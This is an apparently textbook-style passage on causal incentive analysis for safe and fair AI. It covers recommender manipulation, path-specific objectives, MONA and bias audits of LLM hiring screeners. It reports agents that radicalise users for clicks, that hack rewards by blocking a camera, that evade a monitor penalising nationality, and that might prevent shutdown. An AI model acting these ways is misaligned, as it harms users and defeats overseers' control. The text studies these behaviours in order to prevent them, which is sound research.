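The theorem covers a single decision. A later overview by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describes two ways to handle several decisions: holding all the others fixed, or treating the whole sequence as one choice of policy. Holding decisions fixed is unrealistic if other people adapt. For example, if families learn that the university favours certain schools, some will move to be near them. Treating the sequence as one choice works only for a single agent, and it hides which decision an incentive belongs to. The overview also reports a complete graphical test for value of information when one agent makes several decisions and remembers enough of what it has seen.

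### Unfairness introduced by training

A response incentive exists even if the predictions only reproduce an inequality already in the grades. In the numerical example, the average grade and the average prediction both differ by 0.16 between the groups. Training can also widen such gaps or create new ones. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) measure this in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* by comparing the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average labels, the true outcomes used in training. If the prediction gap is larger, training has introduced unfairness.

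In one example, a model predicts who will pass a hiring test from whether they studied maths or statistics. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%. Among applicants, 80% of men and 20% of women studied maths. The pass rates for men and women therefore differ by only 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2 percentage points.

If training minimises squared error, the optimal model predicts a 0.51 chance of passing for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates, and the gap between men and women stays at 1.2 points. If it must instead predict "pass" or "fail" and training minimises the number of errors, the optimal model passes all the maths graduates and fails all the statistics graduates. It passes 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 60 points.

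Squared error is one of the loss functions for which the optimal prediction is the expected outcome. Ashurst and colleagues prove that an optimal model trained with such a loss can widen the gap only if the protected attribute has value of information. In the hiring example, gender has no value of information because it affects the result only through the degree.

Gender does have value of information in another example, where a model predicts a final music test result from an initial test. Men and women have the same aptitude and do equally well on the final test, so there is no gap in the labels. But the initial test is biased, and 10% of women with high aptitude fail it, while no men with high aptitude do. Once we know the initial result, gender and aptitude become related, like the earthquake and the burglar. A woman who failed is more likely to have high aptitude than a man who failed.

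These are the optimal predicted chances of passing the final test, calculated from the pass rates in the example:

| Initial test | Gender withheld | Gender included, men | Gender included, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.136 |
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |

(Ashurst and colleagues print 0.01 for men who failed, but their pass rates give 0.05.)

If the model doesn't receive gender, its average prediction is 4 points higher for men than for women, although their results are the same. The gap disappears if the model receives gender. The insurer example led to the same conclusion, and Ashurst and colleagues prove that it doesn't depend on linear equations. If the protected attribute is an input and training uses a loss of this kind, an optimal model never widens the gap.

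The guarantee covers only group averages. Including gender slightly lowers the predictions for women who passed the initial test. A talented woman who failed gets a prediction of 0.136, but if she had been a man, she would have passed and got 0.907. So the predictor is still counterfactually unfair, even though it treats the two groups equally on average. The gap between the groups can also return if the school accepts everyone above a cut-off of 0.5, because this turns the predictions into yes-or-no decisions. Ashurst and colleagues note that accepting each person with a probability equal to their prediction would avoid this, but a school might find the lottery hard to defend.

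Training can also move an effect from a forbidden path to a permitted one. Suppose human reviewers give maths and statistics degrees 5 points each, but add a point for men and deduct one for women. If 80% of maths graduates are men and 80% of statistics graduates are women, a model that sees only the degree learns to predict 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics, penalising statistics because more women study it.

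Someone who permitted the path from gender through degree and forbade only the direct path would find nothing wrong with the model. But the path through degree has no effect on the reviewers' scores, while it lowers the model's scores for women by an average of 0.72 points. Comparing averages would not reveal the problem either, because the overall gap has shrunk from 2 points to 0.72. Ashurst and colleagues warn that methods that suppress only the forbidden paths, such as those of Nabi and Shpitser and of Chiappa, risk transferring the effect to permitted paths. They recommend comparing each path's effect on the labels with its effect on the predictions before calling the path fair.

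One experiment measured how often training introduces unfairness in random six-variable models whose graphs allow it. Under the yes-or-no loss, 20% of 1,000 models had an introduced gap of more than 0.01. Under the better-behaved losses, 16% did. Most of the models therefore had little or no introduced unfairness even though their graphs allowed it, but random equations are a poor guide to real admissions.

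### Wanted responses

Designers sometimes want a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI system that should stop when somebody presses its shutdown button. Here the designers want the kind of interference that a fairness rule would forbid. If removing the uninformative links leaves no directed path from the button to the system's decision, some optimal policy ignores the button.

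A response incentive on the button doesn't ensure the right response. The definition requires only that the decision change when somebody presses the button, so a system that continued its task faster would also meet it. The graphical test can't distinguish obedience from evasion. The system might also gain by preventing people from pressing the button, which would be an instrumental control incentive.

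## A content recommender: protecting users' opinions from the agent

In the fairness examples, a fact about a person must not influence a decision. Keeping an agent from interfering with the people who might press its shutdown button reverses this direction, because the agent must not use its decisions to influence them.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an algorithm that recommends posts to the users of a website and earns reward when they click. Its designers want it to recommend posts that suit each user's interests, not polarising posts that change users' opinions and make their clicks more predictable.

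Security researchers draw a similar distinction between confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality stops secret inputs from influencing public outputs, while integrity stops untrusted inputs from influencing trusted data. Under integrity, for example, nothing a visitor types into a company's website can alter its payroll. The noninterference formula P(h1, l) = P(h2, l) can express either one. For integrity, h stands for an untrusted input and P for the trusted data. In the recommender, the untrusted input is the choice of posts, and the trusted data are the user's opinions.

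Taken literally, this would require each user's opinions to be the same whatever the website showed them, and any informative article would violate that. Unlike a university, which can withhold race from its grade predictor, a website cannot stop readers from thinking about what they read. Researchers have therefore proposed a weaker requirement, that the agent gain nothing by changing users' opinions.

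### Reward for clicks

A variable has an instrumental control incentive if an agent can gain utility by influencing it. The causal influence diagram for the recommender includes these arrows:

- posts → clicks
- posts → later opinions → clicks
- original opinions → later opinions

To test for the incentive, we look for a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility. Without such a path, there is no incentive, whatever the equations are. If there is a path, some equations that fit the diagram produce an incentive. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, but her original opinions do not, because no post can change what she thought before she saw it.

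In an invented example, a recommender shows a user one post a day for two days, each about either gardening or political outrage. The user starts out moderate. An outrage post makes her radical by the next day, and a gardening post leaves her moderate. The table gives her chance of clicking.

| User's opinions | Gardening post | Outrage post |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Radical | 0.2 | 0.8 |

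Two gardening posts earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks on average, and two outrage posts earn 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The best policy therefore gives up 0.2 clicks on the first day to have a radical user on the second.

Everitt and colleagues define the incentive with a nested counterfactual. Let U be the agent's utility, X the variable and X_d the value X would have taken under another decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

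E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes. On the left, X responds to d while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made. This is a path-specific effect, of the kind used for Berkeley admissions, along the paths through X. In the example, we keep the outrage post on the first day but give the user the moderate opinions she would have had after a gardening post. The best post on the second day is then gardening, and the total is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Since 0.8 is not 1.1, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

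Learning algorithms can find such strategies without hints from their designers. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a simulated media service in which Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to make recommendations that shifted users' preferences.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model predicts whether the original user would click on each post. In the example, the recommender would earn 0.5 for a gardening post and 0.3 for an outrage post on either day, so it would show gardening twice. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but her opinions no longer affect the reward, so the path through them from posts to reward is gone. The recommender still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, which is what the designers want.

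The model has to predict what users would click given their original opinions, before the recommender influenced them. If the designers trained it on the clicks of people who had already read a day of outrage posts, it would learn that such posts get many clicks, and the recommender would still earn reward for clicks that reflect radicalised tastes. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the website offered it on its own.

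Freezing the user creates another problem, which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls lock-in. In its example, a man named Bob wants to see conspiracy theories only if he already believes in them. If he is a believer when the designers record his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back in if he later loses interest on his own. Recording his preferences again might not help, because he will keep asking for conspiracy theories as long as he believes in them.

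### Leaving a path out of the objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea of the frozen user. They call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs are delicate because few people would trust a website to rank them, and someone who set out to distort them might succeed. A share price can also be delicate, since the law may forbid a trader to move it on purpose.

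A path-specific objective credits an action only for the effect it has on reward along permitted paths. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, π the policy for later actions, and Z the delicate variables. Up to a constant, the objective is

U_{π, a, Z_ā},

the return that follows from a, but with Z at the value it would have had under ā. The recommender would apply it each day as follows.

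1. Work out how the user's opinions would develop if it showed the default post.
2. For each post it could show, add up the expected clicks that would follow, using the opinions from step 1.
3. Show the post with the highest total.

When the default is a gardening post, the calculation treats the user as moderate on the second day, whatever the recommender shows on the first.

| First post | Clicks that really follow | Path-specific objective |
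|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Outrage | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours outrage, while the path-specific objective favours gardening. The 0.8 also appears in the incentive test because both calculations remove the effect that runs through her opinions.

The recommender still responds if opinions change for other reasons. Suppose an election makes the user radical overnight. On the second day the recommender starts from her actual opinions and shows an outrage post, which earns 0.8 instead of 0.2. Farquhar and colleagues show the same behaviour in a small test world, where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific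 objective takes the long way. When Farquhar and colleagues made this second agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

Designers have to choose the default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options. The most principled is to pick a trustworthy policy and simulate how the delicate variables would develop under it. Designers who can't do that can write down a rule for how those variables usually develop, or hold them at their current values.

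The choice of default can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the recommender can also invite the user to follow a political channel. The invitation earns 0.4 clicks on the first day. Following the channel makes no difference to a moderate user, but it raises a radical user's chance of clicking on an outrage post from 0.8 to 0.95. If the default is a gardening post, the invitation scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and loses to gardening, which scores 1.0. If the default is an outrage post, the scores are calculated for a radical user, even when the actual user is moderate. The invitation then scores 0.4 + 0.95 = 1.35 against 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for gardening, so the recommender would invite a moderate user to follow the channel.

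If the channel also affects her opinions, experiments cannot determine the objective. Following the channel would then be a recanting witness, like the neighbourhood in the recidivism example, because it would affect her clicks both directly, which is permitted, and through her opinions, which is forbidden. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that data from experiments suffice only for effects one step ahead. Beyond that, designers need a simulator, in which they can run the same user twice with different posts. The simulator must contain equations for how people's opinions change, and nobody knows these well. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to learn them from users' behaviour, predict how a recommender would shift preferences before deployment, and penalise unsafe shifts. In simulation, the penalised recommenders stayed closer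 to the shifts that the paper counts as safe.

A poor simulator does less harm here than a wrong causal model does to the law school's predictor. If the website's simulator mispredicts how opinions develop, the recommender may choose worse posts, but it still has no incentive to change opinions, as long as the opinions used in the calculation don't depend on the post being considered. The designers must still list the right delicate variables. If they protect political beliefs but overlook anxiety, and anxious people click more, the recommender still has an incentive to make people anxious.

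The same method can protect a shutdown button. The agent's objective ignores any effect its actions have on whether somebody presses the button, but the agent can still prepare for a press. *Human Control* (2023) notes that this older proposal, called causal indifference, is a special case of a path-specific objective, one that leaves out the path from the agent's action to the person's instruction.

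### A simulated news service

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Users of several types visit a news service, and a small neural network picks the type of article to show them. Each type of user has a level of interest in each type of article and a level of loyalty to the service. Users become more interested in the types of article they are shown. If they like an article, they become more loyal and visit more often.

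Krueger and colleagues also used population-based training, a common method in which many networks learn in parallel and copies of the most accurate ones regularly replace the least accurate. A network becomes more accurate if its earlier recommendations have made its users predictable, so the selection step favours networks that change their users, even though each network learns only to predict the next click. With population-based training, the networks became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

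Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each network to a different copy of the simulated world at every step, so that no network would benefit from the users it had changed. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news service.

Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as an ordinary variable, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good. They left the networks' training alone and changed the score that decided which networks to copy. The new score counted the clicks users would have made if their interests had developed under the default. They tried each of the three kinds of default, using a recommender that picks articles at random as the trustworthy policy. They ran every version 100 times for 2,000 steps.

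All three reduced the change in users' interests by a similar amount, with the simulated random policy doing slightly better than the other two. Accuracy hardly fell, loyalty developed as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Moving the networks between worlds slowed learning, so users' interests changed more slowly at first. But it made the networks more accurate in the end, and users' interests then changed more.

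However, users' interests still drifted considerably under the path-specific objective. They drifted even when the service picked every article at random, because users in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topic, which strengthens the preference whether or not its objective rewards this.

### Influence without an incentive

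The invented recommender can have the same problem. Suppose a moderate user clicks on outrage posts with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3. Under the path-specific objective, an outrage post on the first day now scores 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 and a gardening post scores 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. The recommender shows the outrage post, and the user becomes radical even though her radicalisation adds nothing to the score.

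Noninterference would forbid this, because her opinions on the second day depend on the post. The path-specific objective allows it and only removes a reason to change her opinions, so it protects them only if posts chosen for other reasons are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues call such a variable stable, and they compare stability to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making users type a folder's name before deleting it makes accidents rare, but an attacker can still type the name. Their method suits variables that are safe in this sense but not secure. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many sides, but they admit that stability is hard to prove.

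*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a similar distinction using a definition of intention. An agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Removing such paths therefore rules out intended changes but still allows side effects.

Krueger and colleagues argue that this weakness is often an advantage, because forbidding any change in preferences also forbids changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues examined the stricter rule. They say that a policy influences a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing, which is close to noninterference with inaction as the reference. In most of their examples, the best policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing.

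They also criticise objectives like that of Farquhar and colleagues, which judge results by the preferences a person would have had without the system. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. Without the system he would keep longing and never start. The best policy under those preferences is to push him into poetry, which turns him against it. The objective doesn't count this change in his preferences, even though the system caused it.

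Carroll and colleagues propose a compromise that allows influence if every version of the person, before and after the influence, would like the policy at least as much as inaction. But Bob the believer and Bob the non-believer disagree so strongly about conspiracy theories that only inaction meets this condition. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives they compared either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful.

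Another way to protect a person from an agent starts from statistical independence instead of causal paths. A system's Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once we know them, make everything inside the system independent of everything outside. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has used a version of this idea to define an agent's boundary. Roughly, the boundary holds over time if, given its state and the state of the inside, nothing outside helps us predict what happens inside next. This definition needs no default action or list of permitted paths, and we can in principle test it with data. But it restricts correlation, so it can miss influence that leaves no correlation, as in the earlier example of the coin. It also permits anything that enters through the boundary. Posts reach the user's mind only through her eyes, so a recommender that radicalised her by showing her posts full of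 outrage would leave her Markov blanket intact.

### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is a later method that does not require deciding which variables are delicate. It is designed to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks for the rest of the task.

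This cuts every path from an action through later states to reward. The paper proves that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all current and later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The recommender that earns predicted clicks is a special case in which approval replaces the real reward entirely. Nobody has to simulate the user's opinions or choose a default action, but the overseer alone now has to anticipate the long-term effects of actions.

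In one experiment, a language model assessed loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to let nationality affect its decisions, despite a monitor that penalised any mention of it. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing the nationality on otherwise identical applications, which greatly reduced the model's score. The same change made no difference to a model trained with MONA.

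The protection failed when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and approval was based on a score of its decision. Nationality affected the decisions again, because the first step could earn reward through its effect on the second. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action seems sensible without seeing how it turns out.

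MONA does not address harm within a single step. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, and a recommender that looks one post ahead can still choose a post that provokes outrage if that post will get the most clicks. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks at once but later loses the website its users' trust. A recommender would take that loss into account only if it had a longer horizon.

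Setting the horizon to one step also doesn't always make an agent short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues built a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on the current round should never cooperate. But agents trained with population-based training often did, and in three of five runs, Q-learning agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. The Q-learning agents tended to repeat their actions, so when they cooperated, they usually also received the reward for having cooperated in the previous round.

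Another MONA experiment takes place on a small grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects the box falling in. By blocking the camera, the agent can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data published with the original experiment and found that an ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, while a MONA agent never did.

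The approval in that experiment came from a perfect calculation of what the agent should do. Heath replaced it with approval from trained classifiers, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. His best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the agent with perfect approval. He trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has had little chance to learn to block the camera, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

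## Résumé screening by language models: causal models that are learned

Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on otherwise identical loan applications and showed that it influenced their model. Researchers use a similar test on language models that screen job applicants, usually changing the name on a résumé. Unlike the insurer's rule or the university's predictor, these screeners come without a list of variables or a causal diagram. If a screener relies on a causal model of people and jobs, it learned that model in training, and the employer who uses it can't look it up.

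### Audits that change the name

The method comes from field experiments in which economists sent employers fictitious résumés with characteristically Black or White names. In one experiment at 108 large American companies, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for White names. Gao, Jiang and Yan repeated it in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) with fourteen language models in place of the employers. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they built four pairs of candidates, with the two candidates in each pair identical except for the name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would advance the candidate to a phone interview.

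GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their sample includes only one model from the older generation.

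The gap between two callback rates is an average, and it can hide decisions that changed in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues also counted the pairs in which the two names got different answers:

| Model | Pairs with different answers, out of 24,024 | Gap in callback rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 (5.8%) | 2.12 points, favouring White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,643 (15.2%) | 3.01 points, favouring Black names |
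| Gemma-4-31B | 547 (2.3%) | 0.67 points, favouring Black names |

Every later model had at least 547 such pairs, including the four whose gap was indistinguishable from zero. If we treat the name as a secret input, all fourteen models violate noninterference.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, because a model might also answer differently for two White names. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models that retrieve résumés for a job can be as sensitive to edits unrelated to race or gender as to edits that signal them. To attribute the changed answers to race, an auditor therefore also needs pairs in which both names signal the same group.

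### Audits that disagree

Other audits have found biases in different directions, sometimes for the same model. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés on a scale from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women about 0.45 points higher than men, although it favoured men in Gao and colleagues' audit. It scored Black men 0.30 points lower than White men. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, Black men's chance of advancing would fall by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's would rise by 1.7.

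Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. Both they and Gao and colleagues suspect that this results from developers' efforts to correct bias after the main training, but this remains a hypothesis. In an earlier study from the University of Washington, three models that ranked résumés favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time.

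The format of the question explains some of the disagreement. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. He then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions. When they rated the same résumés one at a time, the preference for women was negligible.

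Forcing a model to choose between résumés can create a gap in selection rates. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared résumés that differed only in hints about the applicant's ethnic background. When nine models had to pick a winner, they seemed to select candidates from minority groups at 0.39 times the rate of comparable Anglo candidates, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. But the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons.

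Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. Each model rated candidates one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White and other candidates was significant after correction for multiple testing. The hiring data were good enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one an earlier study had found for charitable aid, but the lending and triage data were not.

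Being listed first raised a candidate 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least as large as any that Vohra and Ravikiran measured for race or gender. They also nearly reported a false result from one subsample, in which Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The groups in that subsample had been paired with different applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points once they accounted for this difference.

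### Adding realistic details

Vohra and Ravikiran used deliberately minimal prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave eight models real résumés with changed names, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. The gaps in interview rates were close to zero in this simple setting, but they found that adding the kind of details a real employer would supply can make a gap reappear.

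Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%, and those for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6% to 9%. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

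Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted Tamika Williams for her long experience, engineering degree and leadership, though it noted a concern that she had worked only in government and the military. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because of that background.

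These models are older than the ones Vohra and Ravikiran tested, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The newer models may be less biased, or the minimal prompts may have missed a bias that realistic ones would reveal. An employer that relied on the newer audit would be assuming that its own prompt doesn't bring out such a bias.

### What a name swap changes

A name swap changes the name on a résumé and keeps the applicant's schools, jobs and wording the same. It therefore measures the direct effect of the name, like changing the sex on a Berkeley application while keeping the department the same. A screener that ignored names but marked down everyone who had attended a historically Black college would pass this test. The insurer's engine-only rule would also pass if the same test were applied to the gender field.

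A résumé can reveal an applicant's background even without name-based cues. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés with no such cues and the same declared language, and varied only a closing section on activities and interests. When asked to guess the applicant's background, the models were right 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the cues were explicit, and their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were faint. Yet background barely affected the scores they gave: the common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. The models could often infer background but made little use of it in scoring, just as a program can read a secret without the secret affecting its output.

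Names are also only one of several cues. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled a user's race through a first name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations or African American English. They used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, legal and salary advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave significant racial differences in opposite directions. An audit that used a single cue would have got the majority direction wrong in 32% of cases.

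Each cue changes several things at once. Rewriting a request in African American English changes its grammar and vocabulary as well as what it suggests about the writer. A name can suggest social class as well as race, so an auditor who changes only the name on a résumé can't hold fixed everything else the name conveys.

### Whether race can be changed on its own

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the way such experiments are usually interpreted. She argues that race is a social category, made up partly of the history, treatment and expectations that go with it, so it can't be switched like a name in a field while the rest of the person stays the same. In her view, experiments that claim to isolate the effect of race reduce it to its outward signs.

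Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs. Structural causal models assume modularity, meaning that an intervention on one variable leaves the equations for the others unchanged. A graph with an arrow from sex to department therefore assumes that sex exists separately from facts like department and causes them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these facts are part of being a woman in a given society. Similarly, moving diagonally is part of being a bishop in chess rather than an effect of it, so we can't ask how the game would change if the piece remained a bishop but moved like a rook.

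If they are right, the dispute over Berkeley is partly about what sex is, and anyone who draws an arrow from sex to department has already taken a side. No data could settle whether a social fact is an effect of sex or part of it, so an analyst would have to decide, on moral and social grounds, what may be held fixed when comparing a man and a woman.

Swapping the name on a résumé raises the same difficulty. In the first example of a causal model, people with the same score but different values of A had different background factors. Likewise, two people with identical résumés but different names may have overcome different obstacles to earn those résumés. "Otherwise identical" here means identical on paper, and anyone who uses a name swap has to argue that this is the right comparison.

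One reply, which James Greiner and Donald Rubin developed in 2011, is to study perceived race. The intervention changes the decision maker's belief about the applicant's race when the decision maker first forms an impression. A name on a résumé can change that belief, while everything that happened to the applicant beforehand stays fixed.

This account fits audits well, and Tonneau and colleagues found some support for applying it to language models. They asked the models to guess each user's race and compared the guess with the race the cue was meant to signal. Where the guess significantly affected the advice, its effect was larger than the cue's. For GPT-5.2, inferring that the user was Black rather than White was associated with a $1,239 difference in the recommended salary, while the intended race made a difference of only $238, which was not significant.

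But a name may have only a weak effect on the race a model perceives. In the same data, GPT-5.2 identified users as Black in 99.3% of cases when the prompt stated that they were, and in only 8.6% to 35.6% of cases from Black-associated names, depending on the list of names. An audit that finds no effect of such names may only have failed to change what the model inferred. OLMo-2 never guessed that a user who wrote in African American English was Black, yet it showed the largest differences in response to that dialect. By this measure, it treated the dialect differently without perceiving race. An audit of perceived race would miss that, and so might a rule that forbade only the use of race.

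The reply is also less useful for counterfactual fairness, which concerns a person's actual race and what would have followed had it been different. Its defenders can say that a model needs only well-defined components, such as the neighbourhood someone grew up in or how teachers treated them, each of which could have been different. This approach, called splitting the cause, replaces a question about race with several narrower ones, but Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies again when we ask which components count as race.

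### Editing the model's representation of race

An auditor with access to a language model's internals can also change them. The model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, which every layer of the network updates. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space of activations, so moving along one of them can make the model treat the text as more about a woman and less about a man. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions that correspond to race and gender and removed the differences along them.

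1. They ran the model on invented scenarios that differed in the race or gender of the person, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They took the difference between the two averages, scaled it by how much each number usually varies, and shortened it to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. They measured where each group's average falls along u, and called the midpoint b.
4. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each list of activations v with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u.

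For example, if the group averages are 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2, and the edit sets every activation to 2 along this direction without changing it along the others. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit to every word in every layer.

In the realistic settings, the edit reduced the gaps for four open models to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all. It worked on real résumés even though the directions came from invented scenarios. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan on two small models removed only about half of the bias and generalised poorly to new prompts.

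The side effects varied. Karvonen and Marks measured general knowledge with the multiple-choice test MMLU, and recorded the share of candidates the models accepted:

| Model | Change in MMLU score, in points | Acceptance rate in the realistic setting, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1%, 86.7% |
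| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Closing its 12-point gap by raising one half of the candidates to the other half's rate would lift the average by only 6 points, but the average rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made this model more lenient with everyone.

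The edit acts on race however the model inferred it. In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, either at the historically Black Howard or Morehouse, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, a preference that a name swap would not have found. The edit mostly removed this preference too, although it came from scenarios about names and stated race.

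The edit's broad reach becomes a problem if some paths are permitted. Suppose an employer may count experience of mentoring Black students, because the job involves such work, but may not count the applicant's own race. Both would shift activations along the same direction, and the edit would remove both shifts. Path-specific fairness requires race to have one value on the forbidden paths and another on the permitted ones, while the edit imposes one value everywhere. An engineer could apply the edit only to the words of the name, but later layers combine information from different words, so the effects would soon mix. Karvonen and Marks didn't test this version.

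The edit also doesn't remove the effects race had on the résumé before the model read it. If an employer denied an applicant an internship out of prejudice, the edited résumé still lacks that internship. Chiappa and Gillam's method would try to restore it, using a causal model that the screener doesn't supply.

Erasing an attribute can make a fair rule unfair. The insurer's fair rule added a surcharge if 248 · engine − 749 · gender was at least 1121, and the gender term cancelled gender's effect on engine power. If we fix gender at the midpoint, 0.5, for every driver, the surcharge starts at an engine power of 6.03, which corresponds to an aggressiveness of 0.75 for gender 0 and 0.38 for gender 1. As a result, 37.5% of drivers would get a different decision if their gender were different. Similarly, a screener that had learned to allow for obstacles in an applicant's past would lose that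 ability if the attribute were erased.

### What a capable agent must have learned

These methods test for one attribute at a time, but two theorems suggest that a sufficiently capable screener would contain a causal model of the world it makes decisions about. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, however it was trained.

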